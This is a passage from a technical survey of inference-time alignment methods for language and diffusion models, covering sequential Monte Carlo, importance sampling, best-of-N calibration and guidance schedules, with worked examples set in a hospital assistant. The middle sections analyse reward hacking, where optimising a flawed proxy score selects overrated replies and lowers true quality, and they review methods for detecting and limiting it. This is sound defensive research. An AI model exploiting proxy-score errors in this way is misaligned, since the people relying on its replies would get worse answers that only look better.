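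Splitting the change into steps helps only if the system replaces lost samples between steps. Otherwise, the partial weights multiply to the same final weights as a single change. After each step, the system copies high-weight samples, drops low-weight ones, and alters the copies so that they differ. A common way to alter them is a Metropolis–Hastings move, which proposes a change, such as a rewritten last paragraph, and accepts it with a probability chosen to leave the current target distribution unchanged.

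Sequential Monte Carlo uses the same idea while replies are still being written. It keeps N partial replies, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each particle by one block of tokens from the base model.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by exp(λ(V_now − V_before)), where V estimates the final reward from the text so far.
3. If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, such as N/2, resample: draw N particles at random in proportion to their weights, then reset all the weights to 1/N.

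If V equals the reward on the finished reply, the successive differences in V add up to the final reward. With enough particles, the output therefore follows the tilted distribution even if V is inaccurate on unfinished replies, but an inaccurate V wastes particles. With four particles weighted 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, resampling makes 2.8 copies of the first on average, and each of the others has a 66% chance of disappearing.

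If the staff change the reward halfway through a reply, the system can multiply each partial reply's current weight by exp(λ(V_new − V_old)) and continue generating. But it can't recover the partial replies it has already dropped, and some of those may have suited the new reward better.

*Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) argues that even tempered reweighting can fail if its starting points are poor. In image generation, which the paper studies, each particle begins as random noise. If only a small fraction ε of starting points leads to high-reward images, the number of particles needed can grow roughly as 1/ε. A gentler tempering schedule won't help if no particle starts at one of those points.

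They therefore search for good starting noise before sequential Monte Carlo begins, using parallel tempering. Several copies of the search run at once, each with the reward strength λ divided by a different temperature T, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8. The copies at high T move freely but don't settle, while the copy at T = 1 refines what it has and tends to get stuck. Every few steps, neighbouring copies may swap their current noise, with probability

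min(1, exp(λ(1/T_cold − 1/T_hot)(r_hot − r_cold)))

The swap always happens if the hotter copy's sample has a higher reward. If its reward is 2 points lower, with λ = 1 and temperatures of 1 and 2, the swap still happens 37% of the time.

### A language model version without training

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues apply sequential Monte Carlo to language models without using a trained value function. Their target distribution is the product of a base-model factor for each token and a reward potential for each prefix. The potential is a positive number that rises with the quality of the text so far. Changing the objective requires only new potentials.

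However, the method uses the base model's probabilities π0 raised to the power 4, either token by token or over whole replies, which strongly favours outputs that were already likely. In the painkiller example, doing this over whole replies would increase reply A's probability from 0.6 to 0.94 and cut reply C's from 0.1 to less than 0.001, before any reward is applied. This may suit mathematics, where a model's most likely answers are often its best, but it is a handicap when a new objective calls for replies that are unlikely under the base model.

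Since the particles grow by sampling from the sharpened model, the model's probabilities cancel and the weights depend only on the potentials. These potentials depend only on the text so far, whereas the exact weight would also include the lookahead term, which is the average product of future potentials over all the ways the text might continue. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues prove that, among weights based on the same prefix, the exact weight has the lowest mean squared error as a prediction of the final weight.

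Estimating the lookahead for every particle would take a lot of compute, so the method does this only for duplicated particles with low rewards. After resampling, it proposes a new last block for each of these particles. It then generates two short continuations from the old version and two from the new one, and uses these continuations to decide whether to accept the replacement.

The experiments used 16 particles. For mathematics and science questions, each block was 512 tokens long, and the potentials came from reward models trained to judge partial solutions. For code, each block was 64 tokens long, and the potentials came from running unit tests and checking syntax. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here to train the model on mathematics problems.

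| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Best-of-N, ranked by likelihood | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, no lookahead | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
| With lookahead and repairs | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

The paper's abstract gives 78.4 for the method on MATH500. The comparison with best-of-N is weaker evidence than it appears, because that baseline ranked candidates by the model's own probability, not by the reward. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues don't say whether they used the same unit tests to guide the code and to grade it. If they did, the HumanEval result measures how well the sampler finds programs that pass known tests, which is much easier than writing correct programs without them. GRPO's HumanEval score comes from a model trained for a different subject. With the mathematics-tuned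 Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO was slightly ahead on MATH500, by 78.5 to 78.2.

The clearest evidence is the gain from lookahead and repairs, because both versions of sequential Monte Carlo used the same rewards. The gain held up when the researchers varied the compute. On 82 of the HumanEval problems, the version without lookahead stopped improving at 73%, while the full method reached 94%. Reaching 94% took about 144,000 tokens per problem, equivalent to nearly 300 replies of 500 tokens. None of this computation carries over to the next prompt. If the reward changes, the method can use the new potentials immediately, but it has to start with a fresh set of particles.

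### AISP: moving the centre of the search

Weighting and resampling work with the samples the base model produces. Adaptive importance sampling also uses the scores of those samples to change the distribution from which the next ones are drawn. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind called AISP. It adds a small random vector to the language model's pre-logits, the numbers the last layer uses to compute the logits.

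In each round, AISP draws 32 sets of perturbations, with one vector for each token position, from a Gaussian whose mean starts at zero. It writes a reply with each set, always taking the top token, so the perturbations are the only source of variety. A reward model scores the 32 replies. The new mean is then the weighted average of the perturbations, with weights

W_i ∝ exp(λ r_i − ((1−α)/s²) Σ_t u_t · v_{t,i})

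where u_t is the current mean at token t, v_{t,i} is the perturbation used for reply i, and s² is the Gaussian's variance. To take a simplified case, suppose three perturbations at one position are the single numbers −1, 0.5 and 2, and their replies earn weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The new mean is 1.25, and the next round searches around it. After 32 rounds, AISP returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 replies.

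The second term in the exponent corrects for moving the mean away from zero. Setting α to 0 would apply the full correction, but Kanai and colleagues chose values between 0.999 and 0.99999, which remove nearly all of the correction. Each round therefore tilts the previous round's distribution again, so running more rounds has much the same effect as raising λ.

AISP achieved a higher average reward than best-of-1,024 in all 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. With Llama-3-8B and the UltraRM reward model on one dataset, for example, AISP scored −1.39 against −2.38. GPT-4's judgments favoured AISP less clearly. In the same example, GPT-4 preferred AISP's reply 51% of the time and the best-of-1,024 reply 42%. Across the 12 combinations, AISP was ahead in nine, level in two and behind in one. Higher reward evidently didn't always lead to replies that GPT-4 considered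 better.

A round took 7.75 seconds for replies of 128 tokens, barely longer than drawing 32 ordinary samples. But the rounds must run one after another, so 32 of them take about four minutes, whereas best-of-N can spread its samples over more machines. Kanai and colleagues save some time by processing several prompts together with fewer samples each.

AISP uses the mean to carry what it has learned from one round to the next, and resets it to zero for each new prompt. The reset makes sense because a vector that helped at the twentieth token of one reply has no particular meaning at the twentieth token of another. If the reward changed while the prompt stayed the same, starting from the old mean with the correction almost switched off would let the old objective keep influencing the replies.

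A new reward model also needs a new λ. Kanai and colleagues searched values from about 1.4 to 10 for UltraRM and from about 0.002 to 0.017 for another reward model, Eurus, whose scores are on a much larger scale. (They divide the reward by their λ, so these are the reciprocals of the published numbers.)

### Trust-region twisted SMC: learning a better sampler

Shifting the mean is a simple way to improve the source of the samples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to do this for diffusion models in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The network supplies a twisting function, which multiplies the probability of each possible next state by an estimate of how much reward is likely to follow. The ideal twisting function is the average of exp(λR) over all the ways the diffusion model might finish.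 With it, every finished sample would have the same weight, so none would be wasted.

The method approaches this ideal over several rounds. In each round, it generates a few samples with the current twist and calculates the weights needed to correct them. In a small set, one sample may have nearly all the weight, and training on it would fit the network to that sample's chance features. To even out the weights, the method raises each one to a power τ between 0 and 1. It then trains the network to make the samples more probable in proportion to these tempered weights. It chooses τ to keep the reweighted distribution within a trust region, defined as a fixed KL divergence from the current distribution.

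Suppose four samples have unnormalised weights of 81, 1, 1 and 1. The first holds 96% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 1.1. Under a KL limit of 0.2, the value used in the text experiments, the weights can be raised to a power τ of at most about 0.29. This reduces the first sample's share to 55% and increases the effective sample size to 2.7. If the network fits perfectly, each round covers a fraction τ of the remaining distance to the target, so three rounds at τ = 0.29 would cover about 64% of the original distance.

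In the text experiments, the twisted method used three rounds of 16 samples and reached a perplexity of 29.8, compared with 36.7 for ordinary sequential Monte Carlo with 48 samples. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so lower is better. The twisted method also had a higher grammar score (0.73 compared with 0.39), but this is weak evidence because only its reward included that score. Its output was less varied.

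For images, two rounds of four samples scored 0.979 on ImageReward, the reward that guided the search, while best-of-8 scored 0.945. But best-of-8 did better on two measures that guided neither method, scoring 0.670 against 0.601 on a test of whether images match their prompts and 0.276 against 0.270 on a second model of human preferences. Both methods used eight samples, but that count excludes the computation needed to train the twist, which took 120 updates per round in the text experiments.

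The twist passes from each round to the next, but it predicts one particular reward, and Wang and colleagues tested only fixed rewards. In principle, an old twist could still be a starting point after a small change, because weights calculated against the new target would correct for the twist's mistakes. After a large change, the weights would collapse as they do in the table above, and starting with a fresh twist might be no worse than reusing the old one.

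### VGAS: selection that ignores the reward's scale

All these weights depend on the scale of the reward. Suppose three particles' estimated rewards rise by 0, 1 and 2 in one step. At λ = 1, each resampling draw has a 67% chance of picking the particle with the largest rise. If the developers switch to a scorer that ranks the particles identically but gives rewards ten times as large, that chance exceeds 99.99%, and the other two particles are almost certainly dropped.

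Kim's VGAS, a sampler for discrete diffusion models, avoids this by standardising the increments. If Δ_k is the rise in particle k's estimated reward, and σ_t is the standard deviation of these rises across the particles at step t, the selection weight is

W_k ∝ exp(Δ_k / (aσ_t))

where a is a fixed temperature, set to 0.5 by default. Multiplying the reward by ten multiplies both Δ_k and σ_t by ten, so the weights stay the same. In the example, the best particle has a 91% chance under either scorer. Subtracting the mean increment would make no difference, since it is the same for every particle and cancels. Swiss-Knife standardises each scorer before adding them up, whereas VGAS standardises the total, so it doesn't balance several rewards against one another.

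Standardising also helps when the reward stays the same. Kim measured the spread of the increments during generation and found that it shrank by a factor of 3.7 to 27.7. A fixed temperature that works early is therefore too weak later, when the estimates are most reliable, and one that works later eliminates most of the particles at the start. In a DNA design experiment, replacing the fixed temperature with the adaptive one raised the median predicted activity from 6.84 to 7.33, and the adaptive version beat the fixed one at every temperature Kim tried. For proteins, predicted stability rose from 0.85 to 1.29.

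VGAS no longer samples from the ordinary tilted distribution. It divides the reward increments by a different σ_t at each step, so the scaled increments don't add up to the final reward. Two particles that finish with the same reward can therefore have different total weights if they gained it at different steps. Only the selection rule is invariant to the reward's scale. VGAS also uses the gradient of the reward to propose better tokens, and the strength of that guidance still needs adjusting when the scale changes. Kim tested the method on DNA, proteins and small molecules, but not on text.

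## Choosing how strongly to follow the reward

Kim's standardised selection weights don't depend on the scale of the reward, but the user still has to choose how strongly the sampler favours high scores. Most methods set this strength with λ, and best-of-N sets it with N. Because real scorers make mistakes, raising either value beyond some point can make the replies worse, whereas with a perfect scorer it would always raise the average true reward.

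### Reward hacking as a winner's curse

A proxy score is a reply's true quality plus an error. Picking the highest-scoring of N replies favours good replies, but also those that the scorer overrates. The same problem in auctions is known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

The effect of N can be shown with a simple example. Let u be the percentile of a reply's proxy score among the base model's replies to a prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and suppose the reply's true reward is u − u¹⁶. This reward rises until about the 83rd percentile, then falls to zero at the top, where the scorer's mistakes are concentrated. Best-of-N returns a reply whose percentile has density N·u^(N−1), so its average true reward is N/(N+1) − N/(N+16).

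| N | Average proxy percentile | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

At N = 16, the replies are no better than single draws from the base model, although their scores are much higher.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found this pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers, and a reward model called OASST chose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by N = 512.

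Raising λ can have the same effect. In the tilted distribution, the average true reward changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards. The covariance is positive while higher-scoring replies still tend to be better. As λ grows, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring replies, and if the two rewards disagree there, the covariance turns negative and the average true reward falls. The average proxy reward keeps rising because its rate of change is the proxy reward's variance, which can't be negative. How far the true reward falls depends on the scorer's error and the base model's coverage.

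### HedgeTune: calibrating against true rewards

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the best setting the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model keep rising. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this threshold using a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores.

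It first converts the proxy scores to percentiles. For best-of-N, it then looks for the N at which

∫ r(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The left side is the derivative of the average true reward with respect to N. Raising N moves probability from percentiles below e^(−1/N) to percentiles above it, and at the threshold the gain and the loss in true reward cancel. In the example above, this happens at exactly N = 4, where the dividing line is the 78th percentile. A standard root-finding method such as bisection locates the solution, and HedgeTune rounds it to a whole number. For soft best-of-N, the corresponding condition is that the covariance between the true reward and the percentile is zero.

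Root-finding is useful because, as the setting increases, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues show that this holds for any bounded, non-negative true reward, provided that a larger setting consistently shifts probability towards higher proxy scores. More precisely, the ratio of a reply's probability at a larger setting to its probability at a smaller one must increase with its proxy score, and the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the setting must be continuous in that score and increase with it. Best-of-N meets these conditions.

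As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 0 in the bottom half of proxy scores, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0 from the 90th to the 99th, and 1 above that. The average true reward under best-of-N is then 0.41 at N = 1, 0.63 at N = 3, 0.29 at N = 25 and 0.63 at N = 100, so it changes direction twice as N grows. The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is plausible for many scorers but not guaranteed.

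Even a single turning point can be a minimum, because the true reward may fall at first and then recover, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. A developer should calculate the average true reward across the whole range of N instead of relying on the root alone. This requires no new replies, because the calibration sample already contains the necessary scores.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. When the rewards are uniformly distributed, the output distribution is very close to the tilted distribution, and its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 higher at the same average reward. The single parameter μ therefore controls how strongly the output follows the reward, as λ does, without the separate choice of sample size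 that soft best-of-N requires.

One experiment used 60,000 replies to a single prompt and a proxy altered to be misleading only at its highest scores. Even when this affected just the top 5% of replies, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

A more realistic experiment used 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. A large reward model supplied the true scores, and much smaller models trained on its preference labels served as proxies. In some runs, 25% of those labels were wrong. With best-of-N, the true reward often rose and then fell, and the right setting avoided the fall. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy. These results show that calibration works when true scores are plentiful, but those scores came from a model, so the results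 don't show that people would prefer the replies.

The method's main drawback is that it needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge or a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune then finds the setting that scores highest under that judge or reward model, even where those scores are wrong.

They describe the calibration as a one-time step, but it can go out of date when the objective changes. Suppose the hospital settles on N = 4 under the true reward u − u¹⁶, and a new objective changes it to u − u⁴, so that high scores become misleading sooner. The best N is now 2, and the old setting of 4 gives an average of 0.30, the same as a single reply. If the new true reward is u − u¹⁰⁰ instead, the best N is 10. The proxy scores contain no sign of either change. (Multiplying all the scores by ten would be harmless, because it leaves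 their percentiles alone.)

### Choosing a target reward instead of a strength

A user can specify the average reward the system should reach and let it work out λ for each prompt, rather than using a fixed λ. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) does this for images with a method called TRAILMIX, which uses the smallest λ at which the tilted distribution's average reward reaches a target τ. This distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the base model of any that reaches the target.

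Suppose the reward is 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones, and the base model produces good ones with probability p. The tilt multiplies the odds of a good output by exp(λ), so the strength needed is

λ = log[ τ(1−p) / ((1−τ)p) ]

For a target of 0.5, this gives λ = 2.20 for a prompt where 10% of the base model's outputs are good, and λ = 0.41 for one where 40% are. Using λ = 2.20 for both would make 86% of the second prompt's outputs good, but would move the output distribution further from the base model than the target requires.

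TRAILMIX doesn't know p in advance, so it estimates λ while it generates. It develops several images in parallel and pauses at set points to finish a preview of each one in a few coarse steps. A reward model scores the previews. If s_i is the score of image i, its sampling weight is proportional to exp(λs_i − h_i), where h_i is the λ-weighted score already applied at the previous pause. Subtracting h_i avoids counting the same evidence twice. TRAILMIX picks the smallest λ for which the weighted average score reaches τ, then resamples the images by weight and continues.

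With few images, this estimate is crude. At the first pause, four previews with 0-or-1 rewards can't produce the correct λ of 2.20 for the harder prompt. One good preview among the four gives log 3, or 1.10, and two give zero. With p = 0.1, there is also a 66% chance that none of the four is good, and then no λ reaches the target. Continuous scores make the estimate less coarse, but the sample is still small.

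Gourabathina and colleagues tested TRAILMIX on two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using ImageReward to steer generation and separate evaluators to grade the results. On prompts that combined several unusual objects, TRAILMIX with four images scored 69.0 out of 100 on the larger version, compared with 62.7 for best-of-8 and 60.0 for a similar resampling method without previews or an adaptive strength. On GenEval, a broader test of whether images match their prompts, TRAILMIX roughly tied with best-of-8, at 69.4 to 69.2. TRAILMIX ran the image network 928 times per prompt, compared with 1,600 for best-of-8, but called the reward model 12 times instead of 8. With only two images, it did worse than both baselines on GenEval.

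These comparisons change both the previews and the strength, so they can't show how much the adaptive strength contributes. Still, the approach suits changing objectives better than a fixed λ does. When the reward changes, the system recalculates λ for each prompt without any true scores, and the developers only need to choose a sensible target on the new scale.

However, the target applies to the proxy reward, so TRAILMIX doesn't detect reward hacking. It also steers hardest where high scores are least reliable. Suppose a scorer passes every good output and 5% of bad ones. If 40% of the base model's outputs are good, 93% of those that pass are good. If only 2% are good, that falls to 29%, and TRAILMIX will use a much larger λ to produce more passing outputs.

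### BoN-DR: estimating each N from ordinary feedback

HedgeTune needs a true score for every reply in its sample, but in ordinary use, people see only one reply to each request and may rate it. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such records to estimate how well best-of-N would have done for each N under consideration.

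The calculation starts from importance sampling. A reply that outscores a fraction F of the base model's other replies is N·F^(N−1) times as likely under best-of-N as under the base model, if ties are negligible. At N = 8, a reply at the 90th percentile should therefore get a weight of 3.8, and one at the median a weight of 0.06. To estimate F, the system draws more replies to the same prompt and compares their scores. This doesn't require the probability of a reply, which providers of commercial models often don't disclose, and the same extra replies work for every N.

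These weights alone would give a noisy estimate, so the method, called BoN-DR, combines them with a second model that predicts the true reward. For each request it calculates

(predicted reward of best-of-N) + N·F^(N−1) × (observed rating − predicted rating)

and averages the results. The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second corrects the bias using real feedback. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. Here the weights follow from the way best-of-N works, so the estimate is right on average even if the prediction model is poor. A good prediction model makes it less variable.

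In a simulation with a flawed prediction model, relying on predictions alone gave an average error of 0.049 at N = 8 and 0.369 at N = 256. BoN-DR's average errors were 0.001 and 0.003. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value about 94% of the time in both cases, but their width grew from 0.052 to 0.455. Most of this widening comes from the weights, which reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 rated replies to about 234 at N = 8 and only 8 at N = 256.

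Choosing the N with the highest estimate can also cause the winner's curse, because the most overestimated N tends to be chosen. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose a more cautious rule, Safe Improvement. For each N, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single reply, corrected for comparing several values of N at once. It picks the N with the highest bound, or stays at N = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the probability that the chosen N is no worse than a single reply is set by the developer, for example at 95%. The guarantee applies to the average over all requests, so replies to some kinds of question could still get worse.

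The researchers tested the method on GSM8K with three language models and two reward models, and revealed whether one stored answer per question was correct. With Qwen3.5-4B and a version of OASST, larger values of N often lowered accuracy. Always using N = 256 and choosing N from predictions alone both frequently did harm. The two rules based on BoN-DR did much better. Of the two, Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than taking the highest estimate.

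Schweisthal and colleagues don't study changing objectives, but their formula implies that the hospital can reuse its old ratings if it only changes the weights on its scorers. It would then rescore the stored replies and recalculate F. If the staff now want something else, the hospital needs new ratings, because the old ones measure the wrong thing. The method assumes that the rated replies came from the unguided base model, so a hospital that already uses best-of-8 would have to keep answering some requests with a single draw.

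### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar replies

HedgeTune and BoN-DR limit N for all replies alike. Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of individual replies that look unlike those the reward model scores reliably. They call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that gives a learning agent a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

The method trains a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of a reply. The training replies are ordinary samples from the base model and need no labels. The predictor becomes accurate on typical replies and stays inaccurate on unusual ones. The system subtracts a penalty, a multiple of the predictor's squared error, from each reply's reward and picks the reply with the highest result. For example, a reply with a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.5 scores 0.5, so the system picks one with a reward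 of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.2, which scores 1.0.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K and also tested it on harder math problems (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
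| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward works best. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being unreliable on problems much harder than its training data. Familiarity may also be a good guide to correctness in these tests because it favours answers in the expected format, which could account for some of the gain. In their example, the reward model ranks a long, wrong answer without the required final line first among 1,000, and the penalty moves it down to 996th. A short, correct answer in the usual format moves from 976th to first.

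The weight on the penalty matters, but it doesn't need fine tuning. With the reward and penalty on a common scale, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 72.5% when the penalty had 20% of the weight, 80.2% at 60% and 81.0% at 80%. Using the reward model's internal representations matters more. When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's output instead, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% at the same N. A more powerful predictor didn't help, because it also reproduced the representations of unusual replies well and so penalised them less.

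The method's penalty can work against a new objective. If the hospital starts asking for replies a twelve-year-old could follow, and the base model rarely writes that way, the penalty will discourage the replies the staff want. Retraining the predictor on the base model's typical replies won't solve this. A new reward model needs a new predictor in any case, because the old one reproduces the previous reward model's representation. Training the new predictor requires only prompts and samples.

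### Diffusion guidance that overshoots its target

Raising λ can also cause problems when the reward is exactly right. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that common guidance methods for diffusion models don't sample from the tilted distribution they target, even in very simple cases.

The ideal twisting function is the average of exp(λR) over all possible endings, and exact guidance follows the gradient of its logarithm. Most systems estimate this average from a few endings, often just one. With one ending, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves λR, so the system steers by the average gradient of the reward. Without the exponential, it no longer gives more weight to endings with higher rewards or accounts for how much the endings vary.

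Suppose the base model's outputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is −(x−3)², and λ is 1. The tilted distribution has mean 2 and variance 0.33. Guidance with one ending per step produces a mean of 3.23 and a variance of 0.14. The outputs are too similar, and their average overshoots even x = 3, where the reward is highest.

Lowering λ doesn't repair this. A constant λ of 0.55 would give the right variance, but the mean would be 2.32. Nor does it help much to use more endings, because k of them can move the result by at most an amount proportional to √(log k). Dandapanthula and Boffi instead vary the strength over time. With t running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished image), they use

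λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λv_t)  where  v_t = σ²(1−t)² / ((1−t)² + t²σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the base model's outputs and v_t is the variance remaining in the final image at time t. In the example, the strength starts at 0.33, reaches 0.5 halfway through and ends at 1. Guidance is therefore weakest when the outcome is most uncertain. For this kind of Gaussian and reward, the schedule gives exactly the right distribution. For real images, σ has no single correct value, so developers must tune it.

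The researchers tried the schedule on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image generator. When they rewarded blueness in a picture of a fox wearing a sweater, ordinary guidance washed out the fox's orange fur. Damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue but kept the fur orange. When they rewarded brightness in one corner of a picture of a welder, ordinary guidance removed the welder, while damping kept him. They report that damping did at least as well across their experiments as using eight endings per step, with an eighth of the computation. The pictures illustrate the effect well, but they are selected examples and don't show how often it occurs.

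Damping doesn't help guidance shift outputs between very different kinds of image. Suppose the base model produces two clusters of outputs equally often, and every output in one cluster has a reward R points higher. The reward is flat within each cluster, so its gradient is zero and guidance leaves half the outputs in the worse cluster. The tilted distribution would put a fraction 1/(1+exp(−λR)) in the better one, or 88% if λR is 2. Running the guided model n times and keeping the best output raises the fraction to 1 − 2^(−n), which is 87.5% for n = 3. A larger n would exceed the tilted distribution's fraction, so n has to be chosen as well.

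### Strength amplifies harmful guidance too

Sometimes the guidance itself points the wrong way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, study this in agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps. A harness is the software around the agent that divides the task into stages and guides its actions. They treat guidance as a weight on each possible sequence of actions, and prove that

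log-odds of staying on course = log-odds without guidance + Γ

where Γ is the logarithm of the average weight on sequences that can still lead to success, minus the same for sequences that can't. If half of the unguided runs stay on course and the promising sequences get three times the average weight of the others, the share rises to 75%. If the weights are the other way round, it falls to 25%.

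With weights of exp(λR), increasing λ can change the sign of Γ, turning helpful guidance into harmful guidance. Wang and colleagues argue instead that it only increases Γ's magnitude, making helpful guidance more helpful and harmful guidance more harmful. As a counterexample, suppose good and bad replies are equally common. Good ones always score 1, while 90% of bad ones score 0 and 10% score 3. The share of good replies rises from 50% to 55% at λ = 0.5, then falls to 48% at λ = 1 and 15% at λ = 2, because the few overrated replies come to account for most of the bad replies' average weight. Guidance that helps in a small trial at low λ can therefore do harm at a higher setting.

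In an experiment on describing charts, the researchers varied the number of guidance steps, not λ. When the guidance steered the agent away from the evidence in the chart, the rate of invented claims rose from 0.20 to nearly 0.90 as they added steps. When the guidance was consistent with the evidence, the rate stayed near 0.35 regardless of the number of steps. This supports the prediction that more bad guidance does more harm, but more good guidance didn't produce a matching benefit.

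### Small controllers that learn the settings

Two papers from March 2026 train a small network to choose decoding settings for a frozen language model. The main settings are sampling temperature and top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together have probability p. These settings control how strongly the output favors the base model's most probable tokens. The network needs a reward only during training, so generation isn't slowed by scoring candidates.

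In *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a controller that adjusts sampling while a language model writes summaries. Before each token, the controller sets the temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 and top-p between 0.8 and 1, based on the model's internal state, its 50 highest logits, the length of the text so far and a measure of the model's uncertainty. They trained the controller with PPO on 100 prompts per dataset. Word overlap with a reference summary made up half the weight in the reward, and other terms covered length, important words, repetition and proper endings.

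When the 2-billion-parameter model Granite-3.3 summarized scientific papers, the controller scored 0.353, compared with 0.275 for a fixed temperature of 0.3. It also beat the fixed temperature on the other two datasets and with a smaller model. But the score was the same reward used in training. With word overlap alone as the score, the controller got 0.169 and the fixed temperature got 0.170. In one run, the reward fell by 44% during training, yet the controller still beat the fixed temperature by 46%. Some of the gain may therefore come from using a different range of temperatures rather than from learning when to use each one.

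In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) use stronger baselines, including the best single setting on validation data and a random mix of the settings available to the controller. They train two controllers, which they call adapters, on mathematics and programming problems. One reads the prompt and the number of attempts allowed, then picks one of several decoding strategies for the whole reply. The other sets the temperature for each token, using the model's internal state and the number of tokens left. The training signal is whether the final answer is correct.

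On a set of competition mathematics problems, the token-level adapter improved first-attempt accuracy by up to 10.2% over the best fixed setting with the same token limit. The prompt-level adapter gained 2–3% with a fixed number of attempts. Training the token-level adapter was unstable until the researchers removed prompts with very sparse or noisy rewards and ignored tokens the model already gave more than 95% probability.

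Temperature is a weak tool for changing objectives because it doesn't change how tokens rank by probability. If the three painkiller replies were single tokens, raising the temperature to 1.2 would increase the probability of specific doses from 0.10 to only 0.13, whereas reweighting the rewards raised it to 0.22.

A trained controller also has its objective built into its parameters. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a separate controller for each version of their reward, and a hospital that changed its priorities would have to train a new one. This takes far less computation than retraining the language model, since the summary controller has only two small layers, but the language model must still write a reply for each training example. Su and colleagues' adapters can handle different limits on attempts or tokens without retraining because the limit is one of their inputs. In principle,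 developers could add the reward weights as another input and train across many combinations, as PARM does for a reward model. The controller could then respond to new weights immediately, but an objective that wasn't included in training would require more training.

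## Responding to new kinds of failure

When people's preferences change, their instructions, choices or ratings usually show it, but a new kind of failure can go unnoticed. Suppose a painkiller comes on the market with a name close to an older drug's, and the assistant starts giving the older drug's dose for the new one. The hospital's priorities haven't changed, so nobody adjusts the reward weights. The staff's choices between drafts may not reveal the problem either, because a clear answer with the wrong dose looks much like one with the right dose. Even once someone spots the error, there may be no reward that can correct it, since neither the helpfulness scorer nor the caution scorer checks whether a dose belongs to the right drug.

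Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, point out that existing methods for finding a reward model's failures rely on prior knowledge of the attributes behind people's preferences, so they don't scale to new models or data. Their alternative uses the reward model itself to guide generation towards replies it misjudges.

Three methods from 2026 address other parts of the problem. One intervenes where the generator is uncertain, another learns from the results of an agent's actions, and the third shifts effort between types of error it has already found.

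### GGRO: intervening where the model is uncertain

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, start from earlier findings that language models tend to go wrong at tokens where they are uncertain. Their method, GGRO, measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution,

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

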